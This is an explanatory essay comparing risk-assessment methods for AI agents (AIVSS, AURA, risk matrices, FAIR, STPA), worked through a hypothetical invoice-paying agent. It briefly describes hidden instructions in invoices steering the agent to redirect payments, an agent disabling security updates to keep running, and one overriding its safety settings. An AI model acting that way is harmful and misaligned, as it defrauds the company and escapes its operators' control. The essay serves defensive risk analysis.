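AIVSS gives each flaw in an agent one score. *AURA* (Agent aUtonomy Risk Assessment; Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) instead proposes scoring each action, either before deployment or while the agent runs. Its software describes the action and its context, chooses the relevant dimensions of risk, scores them and selects a safeguard. A language model can do all of this, with people checking the results.

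To find the dimensions, the two researchers compared 11 governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. Accountability appeared in all 11, transparency and fairness in 10, and privacy and human oversight in 9. Users can add dimensions for their industry or for a particular action. The researchers suggest giving the common dimensions 50% of the weight, the industry dimensions 40% and the action dimensions 10%.

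The score, called gamma (γ), is a weighted sum:

γ = Σ over dimensions d of u(d) × [Σ over contexts c of p(c|d) × s(c,d)]

Here s(c,d) is the risk of the action on one dimension in one context, from 0 to 1. The weight p(c|d) reflects how much each context matters within a dimension, and these weights add up to 1. The weight u(d) reflects how much the dimension matters overall. Dividing γ by the sum of the dimension weights and multiplying by 100 puts every action on a scale from 0 to 100.

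Suppose the invoice agent is about to change a supplier's bank details. The assessors score two dimensions, reversibility (weight 2) and privacy (weight 1), in two contexts: the request came by outside email (weight 0.75), and the supplier has been on file for years (weight 0.25). Reversibility scores 0.8 in the first context and 0.4 in the second, which gives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Privacy scores 0.2 in both. The weighted sum is 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the final score is 1.6 ÷ 3 × 100 = 53.

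Under the paper's sample thresholds, the software approves actions below 30 automatically, applies safeguards between 30 and 60, and sends anything higher to a person. A score of 53 might trigger a request for confirmation. But if the assessors added fairness, transparency and accountability, each with a weight of 1 and a score of 0, the result would fall to 1.6 ÷ 6 × 100 = 27. The software would then approve the change automatically, even though the change is no safer.

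Satta Chiris and Mishra partly address this problem by also calculating the variance of the scores, which is high when one or two dimensions account for most of the risk. They recommend a targeted review in such cases. This protects the company only if its software acts on the variance as well as the average.

People can review the model's proposed dimensions, scores and safeguards. When the software detects uncertainty, for example because it has few similar cases in memory or the scores conflict, it prompts a person with open-ended questions and updates the evaluation with the answers. People can also inspect, edit or delete the stored evaluations, which the software reuses when a similar action comes up.

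This memory saves time but can gradually remove the human check. In the researchers' example, if a user consistently approves sign-ups after a notification, low-risk sign-ups may later go ahead without one. A payments clerk who has approved a year of genuine requests would create the same kind of record. If a language model does the scoring, hidden text in an invoice could mislead it as well as the agent, provided both read it. The paper also warns that language models can invent facts and give different answers to equivalent questions.

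The researchers illustrate AURA with an agent that fills in online forms and creates accounts. Submitting personal data on an untrusted site scores 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, with consent at 0.80, autonomy at 0.72 and reversibility at 0.55. Before submitting, the agent pauses, asks the user to confirm the email address and requires extra identification. The paper lists fewer unintended registrations and data leaks under "Observed Value" but reports no counts of either, with or without AURA. The example shows how the software is meant to work but doesn't test whether the scores are right.

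### Singapore's factors

A third proposal, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, adds properties to the assessment without a new formula. It names the scope of the agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy as factors that determine risk. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed the framework as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced it on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

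A fuller list appears in Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It adds the sensitivity of the domain, exposure to sensitive data, links to external systems and data, and the complexity of the task. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *RT AI TOOLKIT*, a law firm's guide, such factors can affect both the likelihood and the impact of a risk. An assessor could sort them for the invoice agent as follows:

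| Factor | Bears mainly on | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the domain | Impact | It handles company payments |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | It can read and change bank details |
| Scope of actions | Impact | It can pay as well as read |
| Reversibility | Impact | A supplier may return a duplicate payment; a thief will not |
| Links to external systems and data | Both | Outsiders can write to its mailbox, and it can reach the payment system |
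| Autonomy | Both | Nobody approves payments up to €10,000, so errors are more likely to go through and to accumulate |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Matching a standard invoice is simple; resolving a dispute is not |

This is the mildest version of the second view, and it fits easily into ISO/IEC 27005. The assessors keep their five-point scales and use the factors to justify their ratings. The factors include reversibility, which is missing from the ten in AIVSS, although listing it is not enough to measure it as part of a loss. Because the method is so simple, two assessors can agree on all seven factors and still choose different ratings.

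IMDA also recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and external systems at the planning stage. For the invoice agent, the most obvious permission to limit is the one that lets it make payments.

### The invoice agent scored with AIVSS

The assessors score the weakness behind the hidden-instruction attack, which is that the model obeys text in invoices. An attacker can exploit it over the internet with a simple email, without a password, special conditions or anyone at the company taking part. Suppose the assessors rate the loss of integrity, meaning unauthorised changes to data, as low for both the agent and the payment system, and the other losses as none. *YSAR 26 0001 E*, a security notice from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, gives a CVSS score of 6.9 to a website-redirection flaw that matches on all these points.

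The assessors score the agent as it stands, then score it again without the right to make payments or change bank details. In the second version, the agent drafts payments and a clerk releases each one.

| Factor | With payment rights | Without | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | 0.5 | It pays alone; later it only drafts alone |
| Tools | 1.0 | 0.5 | Payments carry high authority; drafts do not |
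| Language | 1.0 | 1.0 | Text in emails affects what it does |
| Context | 0.5 | 0.5 | It uses only invoices and supplier records |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 0.5 | Its output varies within fixed limits |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | Logs show its actions but not the full reasons |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 0.5 | It keeps notes only during a session |
| Identity, multi-agent, self-modification | 0 | 0 | It has a fixed account, works alone and can't change itself |
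| **Total** | **5.0** | **4.0** | |

With payment rights, the uplift is 3.1 × 0.50 × 0.97 = 1.50, and the AIVSS score is 8.4. Without them, the uplift is 3.1 × 0.40 × 0.97 = 1.20, and the score is 8.1. Both scores are in the high band, and OWASP advises treating scores within the same band as equivalent. By that rule, removing the agent's ability to send money to a thief does not count as an improvement.

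The CVSS rating causes much of the problem. OWASP tells assessors to consider every system that a compromised agent could reach through its tools. An attacker who can redirect €1.2 million a day does more than low damage to the payment system, so the assessors should probably rate the loss of integrity as high. The planted-library flaw is just as easy to exploit and gives the attacker the whole host, and its CVSS score is 9.3. If the assessors use 9.3 as a rough stand-in, the agent scores 9.6 with payment rights and 8.1 without them. The difference is now clear, but almost all of it comes from CVSS rather than the agent factors.

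Rearranging the formula explains why the factors have so little effect here. Let k be the factor total divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Before mitigation, the score is then:

AIVSS = (1 − k) × CVSS + k × 10

Version 0.8 therefore still takes an average, but of the CVSS score and the maximum of 10. For the invoice agent with payment rights, k is 0.485, so every flaw starts with 4.85 points. Even a flaw with the lowest possible CVSS score of 0.1 would be rated medium, at 4.9. The more of the ten properties an agent has, the less its score depends on the flaw being assessed. With all ten factors at 1 and an active attack, every flaw scores 10.

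The ten factors also don't cover two of the properties that make the invoice agent unusual. It starts work without being asked, and it works far faster than a clerk. The autonomy factor measures whether a person approves the agent's actions, not whether a person starts them, and no factor measures speed. An agent that paid one invoice a week at a clerk's request, with no further approval, could have the same total score as the invoice agent.

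### From severity to the level of risk

In ISO/IEC 27005 terms, an AIVSS score describes a vulnerability, which is only one part of a risk scenario. The assessors could write 8.4 beside "the model obeys text in invoices" in their list of weaknesses, but they would still need the earlier assessment's estimates of how often such an attack would succeed and what it would cost.

If the average invoice were for €30 instead of €3,000, one to eight days of diverted payments would cost between €12,000 and €96,000, which the company rates 2 for impact. The level of risk would fall from 16 to 4 × 2 = 8, and the company could accept it without treatment. The AIVSS score would remain 8.4, because the flaw and the agent's properties would be the same.

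The assessors also can't use the total as a likelihood rating. CVSS already includes both the ease of an attack and the damage it does, so multiplying an AIVSS score by an impact rating would count the damage twice. It makes more sense to use the answers behind the score. The open mailbox, the missing password and the lack of human approval support a higher likelihood, and the authority of the tools supports a higher impact. Used this way, AIVSS is a detailed checklist for an ordinary ISO/IEC 27005 assessment, which brings the second view close to the first.

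Two of the four scenarios in that assessment, the duplicate payments and the model update, involve no attacker. CVSS doesn't fit them well because its questions are about how someone would exploit a flaw. OWASP works around this when it scores a logging defect by asking what rights a user would need to trigger it. An assessor could do the same for the duplicate payments, but the answer would describe an attack that isn't part of the scenario.

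OWASP suggests entering the scores in the organisation's risk register with reasons and potential impacts, and warns that they should be one of many inputs. It also proposes a committee that uses the scores and its own judgement to classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk. The classification determines how much testing the agent needs before release. A rough measure of severity may be enough for that purpose.

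### Overlap, weights and evidence

Critics can object that such scores count some facts more than once. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an agent has access to internal development tools. That access raises the CVSS score because the damage can spread to other systems. It also adds a full point for tools, and the agent's links to other agents in the same development system add another. In another example, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. Those credentials raise the CVSS impact and also add full points for persistence and identity.

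The formula limits the effect of this overlap. The tool-misuse flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4, so all ten factors together can add at most 0.6. Without the points for tools and multiple agents, the final score would be 9.8 instead of 9.9. The overlap rarely changes a decision, because the facts counted twice are mostly those that already raised the CVSS score close to its limit.

Overlap can do more harm when it lowers the score. If a clerk must approve every payment, assessors can lower the autonomy score for that reason and then count the same approval as a strong control. Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, which would reduce the score for the invoice agent without payment rights from 8.1 to 5.4. It also caps every AIVSS score at 6.7, so a flaw that would otherwise score 10 becomes medium. The choice of this multiplier therefore matters more than most of the ten factors.

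Some factors also tend to occur together. An agent that runs on a language model usually takes plain-language instructions, varies in its output and is hard to trace. In version 0.8, OWASP gives opacity the full point in all ten examples and autonomy the full point in nine. A factor that is the same for almost every agent raises their scores but doesn't help a company decide which agent to restrict first.

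The weights rest on expert judgement alone. Each of the ten factors counts for a tenth of the total, so self-modification counts as much as access to tools. OWASP lists the most influential factors for each kind of flaw, but the formula gives them no extra weight. OWASP describes the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as a provisional value that its contributors agreed on and that data from real deployments should later correct.

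The history of the scores is another reason for caution. In version 0.5, OWASP wrote that it had adjusted the factor totals "to align with the specified risk ranking". The ranking therefore helped determine the scores it should have been based on. Seven of the ten printed totals were also higher than the sum of their listed factors. For tool misuse, the factors add up to 7.0, but the printed total was 8.5.

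The totals in version 0.8 are all added correctly, but the example scores depend heavily on the formula and the people applying it. In version 0.5, the ten scores ranged from 3.0 to 8.7 and none was critical. In version 0.8, they range from 7.1 to 10.0 and seven are critical. The factor total for the planted library rose from 1.0 to 6.5, although the attack had not changed. OWASP now gives that example a full point for non-determinism because the attacker's code might activate unpredictably, but this is a property of the malicious code, not the agent.

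OWASP chose three levels for each factor to make scoring simple and repeatable. That is a reason to expect independent assessors to agree, but it doesn't show that they do. Even the worked examples depart from the rubric. In one, an agent in a water-treatment plant gets a full point for self-modification because it overrides its safety settings, although the rubric gives half a point for changing settings.

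For the invoice agent, disagreement over the factors would make little difference. A lenient assessor might arrive at a total of 4.0 and a strict one at 6.5, which gives scores of 8.1 and 8.9, both high. The CVSS answers matter more. In the example where an attacker shifts an assistant's goal, the score of 2.1 assumes that the attack is difficult and requires a user's active involvement. OWASP noted in version 0.5 that assessors could change both answers, since simple instructions sometimes work and an agent may find them by itself. The flaw in Yokogawa's notice has similarly low impacts but scores 6.9, because it is easy to exploit and needs no user.

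In December 2025, OWASP asked its contributors to rank the ten risks, and it treats the results as a form of outside validation. The respondents put access-control violations first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation, but goal manipulation ranks last under the formula. This may be partly because OWASP's example of goal manipulation is mild, while the respondents probably had worse cases in mind. The average rankings of the ten risks covered at most 31% of the possible range, which OWASP takes as a sign that the risks depend on each other. Disagreement among the respondents could also produce this narrow range, because high and low rankings cancel out in an average.

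A better test would compare the scores of many agents with what later went wrong with them. OWASP lists the analysis of disclosed incidents among the ways to improve AIVSS, so it sees this as future work. The comparison will probably be difficult, because OWASP found, according to VPN Central, that the number of published security warnings about agent software appears to depend on how many people use and examine it, not only on its autonomy. A popular agent with little autonomy could therefore accumulate more warnings than an obscure, highly autonomous one, even if the obscure one is more dangerous.

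The designers concede several of these points. OWASP states that AIVSS scores rank flaws but don't measure how much worse one is than another, and it tells users not to average them. It revised version 0.5 after more than 1,000 public comments and presents version 0.8 as open to further change. It is also developing a decision tree that would help assessors use the scores to choose a course of action. Satta Chiris and Mishra let users change every dimension, weight and threshold in AURA, and they want test results to guide later adjustments. Companies can therefore fit the method to their own agents, but two companies that choose different weights can't compare their scores.

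## Third view: replace ratings with loss estimates or hazard analysis

AIVSS and AURA give assessors more numbers to combine, but supporters of the third view object to combining ratings at all. On the company's scales, a likelihood of 4 means "1 to 10 times a year", and an impact of 3 means an amount between €100,000 and €1 million. Multiplying the two ratings gives 12, which is neither a frequency nor a sum of money. Some critics want to replace the ratings with probabilities and amounts in euros. Others, mostly from safety engineering, want to leave likelihood out and look for the decisions that could lead to harm.

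### The arithmetic of risk matrices

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales to explain the objection. On a ratio scale, such as weight or money, 4 is twice as much as 2, so multiplication makes sense. On an ordinal scale, such as school grades or places in a race, only the order has meaning. Replacing ratings such as "high" and "moderate" with numbers makes multiplying them seem reasonable, even though the numbers still show only order.

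The numbers chosen for the levels can change how risks rank. In the first assessment of the invoice agent, duplicate payments scored 4 × 3 = 12 and ranked above stolen credentials, which scored 2 × 5 = 10. Krisper lists other common ways to number five levels, including 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which would give both risks a score of 32. Adding the original ratings also produces a tie, at 7. Addition suits the company's scales better than multiplication because most levels are several times larger than the one below, so adding ratings roughly corresponds to multiplying the amounts they represent. Car makers also add their ranks for severity, exposure and controllability in the hazard analysis of ISO 26262, their functional safety standard.

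A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose one fault costs the company €120,000 twice a year. It rates 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, which gives a level of 12, so the company must treat it. Another fault costs €9 million once in six years. It rates 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact, which gives a level of 8, so the company accepts it. The first fault costs €240,000 a year on average and the second €1.5 million, so the company would spend its money on the smaller risk.

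The best-known critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the American risk analyst Tony Cox. It showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Cox found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" where frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, because its users would do better by choosing at random.

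A matrix with two levels for frequency and two for severity is enough to show this. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with the boundary at 0.5, and every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.40 and a frequency of 0.35 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it a low risk, and its frequency times its severity is 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.70 and a frequency of 0.05 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it medium, but its product is only 0.035. Under these conditions every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so the matrix gets all such comparisons wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

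Better boundaries cannot fully solve the problem. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that risks of equal size lie along a curve, while cell edges are straight lines. Some cells therefore always contain risks from both sides of the curve. Cox proposed rules to limit the effects of this mixing, one of which is that a small increase in both estimates must not turn a low risk into a high one. For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, his rules permit only one pattern, in which the top-right cell is high, the bottom row and left column are low, and the rest are medium.

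The matrix that Anbiaee and colleagues used for agent protocols doesn't follow this pattern. It rates medium impact with low likelihood as a low risk, and high impact with medium likelihood as a high risk. These two cells touch at a corner, so a slight change in both judgements could move a weakness from low to high. Such inconsistencies seem common. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes a review that found most papers had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones.

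Defenders reply that a matrix is meant to start a discussion and separate the obviously serious risks from the trivial ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The data met his condition because the more severe infections were much rarer (the correlation was −0.81). The matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category, although the largest risk in the low category was a thousand times the smallest. The researchers produced an outright error only after generating four artificial hazards from a curve fitted to the real ones. The matrix rated two of these medium, although their estimated risks (0.21 and 0.50) were well below that of a virus rated low (10).

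This suggests Cox's problem is less common in practice than in theory, but the test covered only twelve hazards from one field, none of them high risk. Vatanpour and colleagues advise organisations to keep their matrices but to use the results to inform decisions rather than to settle them. The company in the worked example didn't follow that advice. It decided whether the agent could run based only on the scores, blocking it at 16 and allowing it to start at 9 or less.

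### Estimating losses with FAIR

A company can replace ratings with monetary loss estimates and still follow ISO/IEC 27005, which allows quantitative techniques. The practical obstacle is the work needed to produce the estimates. Brunner, Sauerwein and colleagues surveyed 26 organisations in Germany, Austria and Switzerland (*Risk Management Practices in Information Security*, 2020) and found that security teams relied heavily on manual data collection and on decisions that could be subjective.

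The most widely known method of this kind is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which The Open Group, an industry body, publishes as a standard. FAIR describes a risk with two quantities. Loss event frequency is how many times a year the loss occurs, and loss magnitude is what one occurrence costs. Multiplied together, they give the average loss per year:

Expected yearly loss = loss event frequency × loss magnitude

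This multiplication is valid because both quantities are on ratio scales. If assessors can't estimate the frequency directly, they can split it into the number of attempts a year and the probability that an attempt succeeds. This probability depends on how capable the attacker is and how well the controls resist. FAIR calls it "vulnerability", a term ISO/IEC 27005 uses for a weakness. Assessors can also split the magnitude into primary and secondary losses. Primary losses fall on the company directly, such as the missing money and the hours spent recovering it. Secondary losses come from other people's reactions, such as a supplier's lawsuit.

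A FAIR analysis would use the first assessment's estimate of two successful hidden-instruction attacks a year directly. The first assessment converted that estimate to a rating of 4, which covers anything from one to ten attacks a year.

Two other risks show what the method adds. The first is routine error, such as misreading an account number. If the agent gets one payment in 20,000 wrong and pays 100,000 invoices a year, it makes five wrong payments a year on average. At €3,000 each, the expected loss is €15,000 a year.

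The second is a rare incident in which the agent pays many invoices wrongly before anyone stops it. The assessors put the chance at 5% a year. In nine cases out of ten the incident costs €180,000, and in the tenth, when people take much longer to notice, it costs €1.44 million. The average incident costs 0.9 × €180,000 + 0.1 × €1,440,000 = €306,000. Multiplying this by 5% gives an expected loss of €15,300 a year.

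The two averages are almost equal, but routine errors cause a small loss nearly every year, while the rare incident costs nothing in 19 years out of 20. When it does happen, it can cost as much as 96 years of routine errors. An expected loss therefore avoids the invalid arithmetic but doesn't show how bad a year could get.

For this reason, people who estimate losses usually simulate them as well. Krisper recommends that assessors give a plausible range for each quantity instead of a single figure. They might put the error rate between one in 50,000 and one in 10,000, and the yearly chance of the rare incident between 1% and 15%. A computer draws a value from each range, simulates one year, and records the total loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The results form a loss exceedance curve, which gives the probability that a year's losses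 will exceed any given amount.

The two risks are simple enough that parts of their curves can be calculated by hand. The figures below are based on the original estimates and on the assumptions that routine errors are independent and that the rare incident happens at most once a year.

| Chance that a year's loss exceeds | Routine errors | Rare incident |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 99.3% | 5% |
| €15,000 | 38% | 5% |
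| €30,000 | 1.4% | 5% |
| €100,000 | Almost none | 5% |
| €1 million | Almost none | 0.5% |

The company can now state its risk appetite as a point on the curve. If it tolerates a 1% yearly chance of losing more than €1 million, it can accept the rare incident as estimated. If three in ten cases were the expensive version instead of one in ten, the chance would be 1.5% and the company would have to act. Ratings on the five-point scales can change because of less important differences. Routine errors rate 4 × 1 = 4, and the expensive version of the incident rates 2 × 4 = 8. Its likelihood rates 2 because a 5% chance is exactly once in 20 years, the threshold for that rating. At 4%, its likelihood rating would drop to 1 and its level to 4, the same as for routine errors.

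The assumption that errors are independent needs more scrutiny for an agent than for a group of clerks. Clerks make different mistakes, but an agent that misreads one supplier's invoice layout will probably misread the next invoice with that layout too. Suppose the wrong payments come in batches of ten, one batch every two years on average. The expected loss is still €15,000 a year, but the chance of losing more than €30,000 in a year rises from 1.4% to 9%.

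Amounts in euros also let the company compare a risk with the cost of treating it, which a risk level of 8 does not. Having a clerk release every payment would take about 830 hours a year. If an hour costs €40, that comes to €33,200, which is more than the €30,300 expected loss from both risks together. On expected loss alone, the clerk would not be worth paying for, even if the clerk caught every error. The company might still want the clerk if a loss of €1.44 million would leave it unable to pay its staff.

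### What insurers know about losses

Insurers have to price rare losses, so their experience is a good test of whether the necessary data exist. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of insuring AI agents, and its contributors include staff of insurers, brokers and AI developers. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which issues a standard for AI agents and so could benefit from the audits the report recommends.

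Trout and colleagues say data on the cost of agent incidents are scarce but growing quickly. Public incident databases rarely, if ever, include exact costs. Companies have detailed records of their own failures but seldom share them, and many lawsuits end in private settlements. Some failures go unrecorded because an agent can produce plausible but wrong results without crashing.

The cost of an incident is easier to estimate than its frequency. An insurer can often extrapolate from similar incidents that didn't involve AI, since a data breach costs about the same whether a person or an AI agent causes it. The invoice company could likewise use the banks' experience with forged payment requests. To estimate frequency, the insurer needs to know how often this particular agent fails, and ordinary fraud statistics don't include that.

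The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80% over the period. The company warns that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. It also found that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive, which an average rate per use does not show.

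Insurers care about this difference for the same reason the invoice company does. An insurer must hold much more capital for the same expected loss when losses vary widely, so it charges more for cover. Insuring against the rare incident would therefore cost more than insuring against routine errors, even though their average losses are the same.

The insurance market reflects this uncertainty. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, and several large ones have filed their own exclusions. A few specialists sell policies that explicitly cover AI, with limits of up to $50 million. That would be enough for any of the invoice agent's scenarios, but Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive, in short supply and often narrow. They also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying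 model, because one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. A policy with that exclusion might not cover the wrong payments that follow a model update.

The main objection to loss estimates is that there is little data to base them on. A figure of €15,300 looks more precise than a rating of 2 × 4, but the 5% used to calculate it may be a guess. Past losses are also a poor guide if the technology changes quickly, and Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months.

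Supporters can reply that ratings depend on the same guesses but hide them. One such guess is that the agent obeys one forged email in 25. A range such as "between one in 100 and one in ten" makes the uncertainty visible, and the simulation carries it through to the result. The company needs better data only if its decision changes between the two ends of the range, and it then knows which figure to investigate first.

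Trout and colleagues suggest tests as a partial substitute for loss records. In performance evaluations, testers run the agent on realistic tasks and count its failures, which gives a rough failure rate. In red teaming, they attack the agent to find out how much damage it could do, which helps set an upper limit on the loss. Unlike industry averages, both kinds of test cover the current version of the company's own agent, but whether the measured rates hold in real use is disputed.

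In the 1970s, insurers of commercial nuclear power had little data on serious accidents but estimated their frequency at about one per 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period had estimated one per 20,000. Careful estimates from limited data can therefore be useful, but two expert estimates can differ by a factor of 50. The insurers also had an easier task than people assessing AI agents, because reactors change far more slowly.

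More data would not help with a scenario that nobody has thought of. Krisper prefers quantitative methods on almost every other point and is developing a tool for them, but concedes that missing factors are hard to detect with either approach. A simulation of the invoice agent includes only the losses that assessors put into it.

### Tracing unsafe decisions with STPA

Hazard analysis addresses this gap by making the search for scenarios more systematic. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for complex systems such as aircraft. STPA treats safety as a question of control. An accident can happen even though every part works as designed, because someone or something gives a command that is wrong for the circumstances. The agent that disables security updates to maximise uptime is an example.

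The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA for agents on similar grounds. They write that security risks in these systems often come from interactions between models, people, tools and data, and that analysing single components is not enough. They suggest STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec, both for systems still being designed and for those in operation, and recommend a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), for investigating incidents. The agencies give no worked example and don't compare STPA with an ordinary assessment, so their advice is expert judgement and doesn't show that STPA finds more.

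For the invoice agent, the analysis could start with the most dangerous permission, the right to change suppliers' bank details.

The assessors first list the losses, meaning the outcomes the company wants to prevent. Here, the losses are money going to someone who isn't owed it and a supplier not receiving money it is owed.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if circumstances are unfavourable. For example, the supplier record contains an account that the supplier doesn't control, and the company can pay into it. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy. In this example, the company must not pay into an account until the supplier has confirmed it.

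The assessors then draw the **control structure**, a diagram of what each person or system controls and what information comes back. The head of finance sets the agent's goal and limits. The agent sends commands to the supplier database and the payment system. The database returns "saved" and the payment system returns "paid".

Drawing these lines shows that the agent gets no feedback on whether the account belongs to the supplier. "Saved" confirms only that the record has changed. Only the supplier's staff know whether the account is theirs, and they will usually complain only when their money fails to arrive. Their complaint goes to the accounts department, perhaps weeks later, and never reaches the agent. The agent could therefore redirect a hundred payments and receive only success messages.

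**Unsafe actions.** STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and the assessors apply each of them to the change of bank details:

| Way of being unsafe | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The agent gives the command when it shouldn't | It changes an account although the supplier has not asked for this |
| The agent doesn't give the command when it should | It keeps an account that the supplier has closed |
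| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It changes the account and pays the next invoice before anyone has confirmed the change |
| The command stops too soon or continues too long | It updates one of a supplier's two records and leaves the other |

**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the assessors work out why each unsafe action might happen. An unrequested change could result from hidden text in an invoice, which the first assessment had already found, but it could also happen without an attacker. The agent's goal is to get invoices paid, and when an invoice's account number doesn't match the record and holds up payment, changing the record removes the mismatch. If a supplier mistakenly prints another firm's account number on an invoice, the agent may change the supplier's record to match without exceeding its permissions.

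A third scenario affects the treatment the company chose earlier, in which a clerk makes the changes after ringing the supplier on a known number. In the control structure, the clerk depends on this number, so the assessors ask who can alter it. Suppose the agent may still update contact details. An attacker emails a new phone number for the supplier, and the agent saves it. Weeks later, the attacker requests a new bank account. The clerk rings the number on file, as the procedure requires, and speaks to the attacker. The first assessment rated the residual risk of hidden instructions at 2 × 3 = 6 on the assumption that the call works.

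The assessors turn these scenarios into requirements. The payment system must hold all payments to a changed account until a clerk has recorded a successful call. The agent may not change phone numbers. When someone requests a change, the software must also notify the supplier at the old address, so that people who know the right account learn of the request before any money leaves.

None of these steps uses a likelihood. The assessors ask whether an action could lead to a loss and what would prevent it, and the answers don't depend on how often attackers try. The company can therefore do the analysis before the agent processes any invoices, and it doesn't have to guess how often a model will obey hidden text, a figure that may change with the next model version. But if the company gives the agent a new tool, the control structure changes and the assessors have to extend the analysis.

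### Priorities without likelihoods

The main objection to STPA is that it doesn't rank its results. The invoice agent has four tools, each with four kinds of unsafe action. With three causes for each of these 16 combinations, the assessors would have 48 scenarios and no indication of which to treat first. A finance director who can pay for five controls needs to know which five. STPA alone is also insufficient for certification, because clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to assess the realistic likelihood of its risks and determine their levels.

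Supporters can answer that the list of controls is much shorter than the list of scenarios. Holding payments to changed accounts guards against any unrequested change, whether it comes from the hidden text, the misprinted account number or something else. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, makes a related argument against matrices. It suggests mapping the possible accidents instead of debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, and then setting priorities among the barriers that prevent those accidents. A company could start with the barriers that block the most scenarios or prevent the worst losses.

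This reply works well for cheap controls. Suppose suppliers make 200 genuine changes of bank details a year and a clerk takes ten minutes to confirm each one. At €40 an hour, the hold on changed accounts costs about €1,300 a year. The company can introduce it without knowing how often attackers will try, because preventing the diversion of one day's payments would cover the cost for centuries. Having a clerk release every payment costs €33,200 a year, so the company needs some idea of how often the agent will be wrong before it decides on that control. It could use STPA to find the scenarios and the cheap controls, then estimate losses only for the few expensive ones.

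## Whether an agent can itself be a source of risk

In the first assessment of the invoice agent, the assessors named an attacker, a faulty payment system, a model supplier and a thief as risk sources. The hazard analysis then identified a loss that can occur without any of them. A supplier misprints the account number on an invoice, and the agent changes the supplier's record to match. The company has to name a risk source to enter this scenario in its risk register, and it isn't obvious that "the agent" is acceptable.

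A security team could list the agent as an asset, like a supplier database, and record what others might do to it. It could also classify the agent as something like an insider, who has legitimate access and may misuse it, or as a risk source in its own right. The choice affects how the company treats the risk. A company protects an asset, for instance by guarding the agent's login key, whereas it limits and monitors an insider. ISO's treatment options include removing a risk source, so the assessors would have to ask whether the company needs the agent for the task.

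### The types of risk source

ISO defines a risk source as an element that can give rise to risk alone or in combination, and an agent plainly fits that definition. The difficulty comes from two notes under it, one dividing risk sources into human, environmental and technical, and the other dividing human sources into intentional and unintentional. A fraudster is an intentional human source, a clerk who mistypes a number is an unintentional one, a flood is environmental and a failed disk is technical. ISO doesn't divide technical sources by intention, presumably because something like a disk has no intentions.

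An agent is technical, but what it does depends on the goal the company gives it. Assessors who classify it as "technical" will probably ask how it could fail. That won't lead them to the scenario with the misprinted account number, because nothing in it fails.

A company can assess the risk from an agent without deciding whether a language model can intend anything. If the company could prevent an event by rewording the agent's goal or instructions, without repairing anything or withdrawing any permission, then the goal is part of the cause and belongs in the risk scenario. A disk failure doesn't meet this test, because rewording instructions wouldn't prevent it.

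Ready-made lists of risk sources make the agent easy to overlook. A course handout from TalTech, a university in Tallinn, reproduces a list of human threats from ISO/IEC 27005, apparently from an older edition. For insiders, it lists the motives of curiosity, ego, intelligence, monetary gain and revenge, along with unintentional errors such as data entry mistakes. The invoice agent has none of these motives, and it doesn't make a data entry error because it enters exactly the number on the invoice.

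MONARC, a risk analysis tool adapted to the 2022 edition, starts each analysis with nine default sources of risk: external attacker, malicious insider, accidental insider, supplier or third party, system failure, software defect, natural event, organisational or process weakness, and "other". The four scenarios in the first assessment fit these easily. For the misprinted account, an assessor could argue for the supplier, a software defect or a process weakness, and might well settle on "other". None of the nine entries would prompt anyone to think of that scenario.

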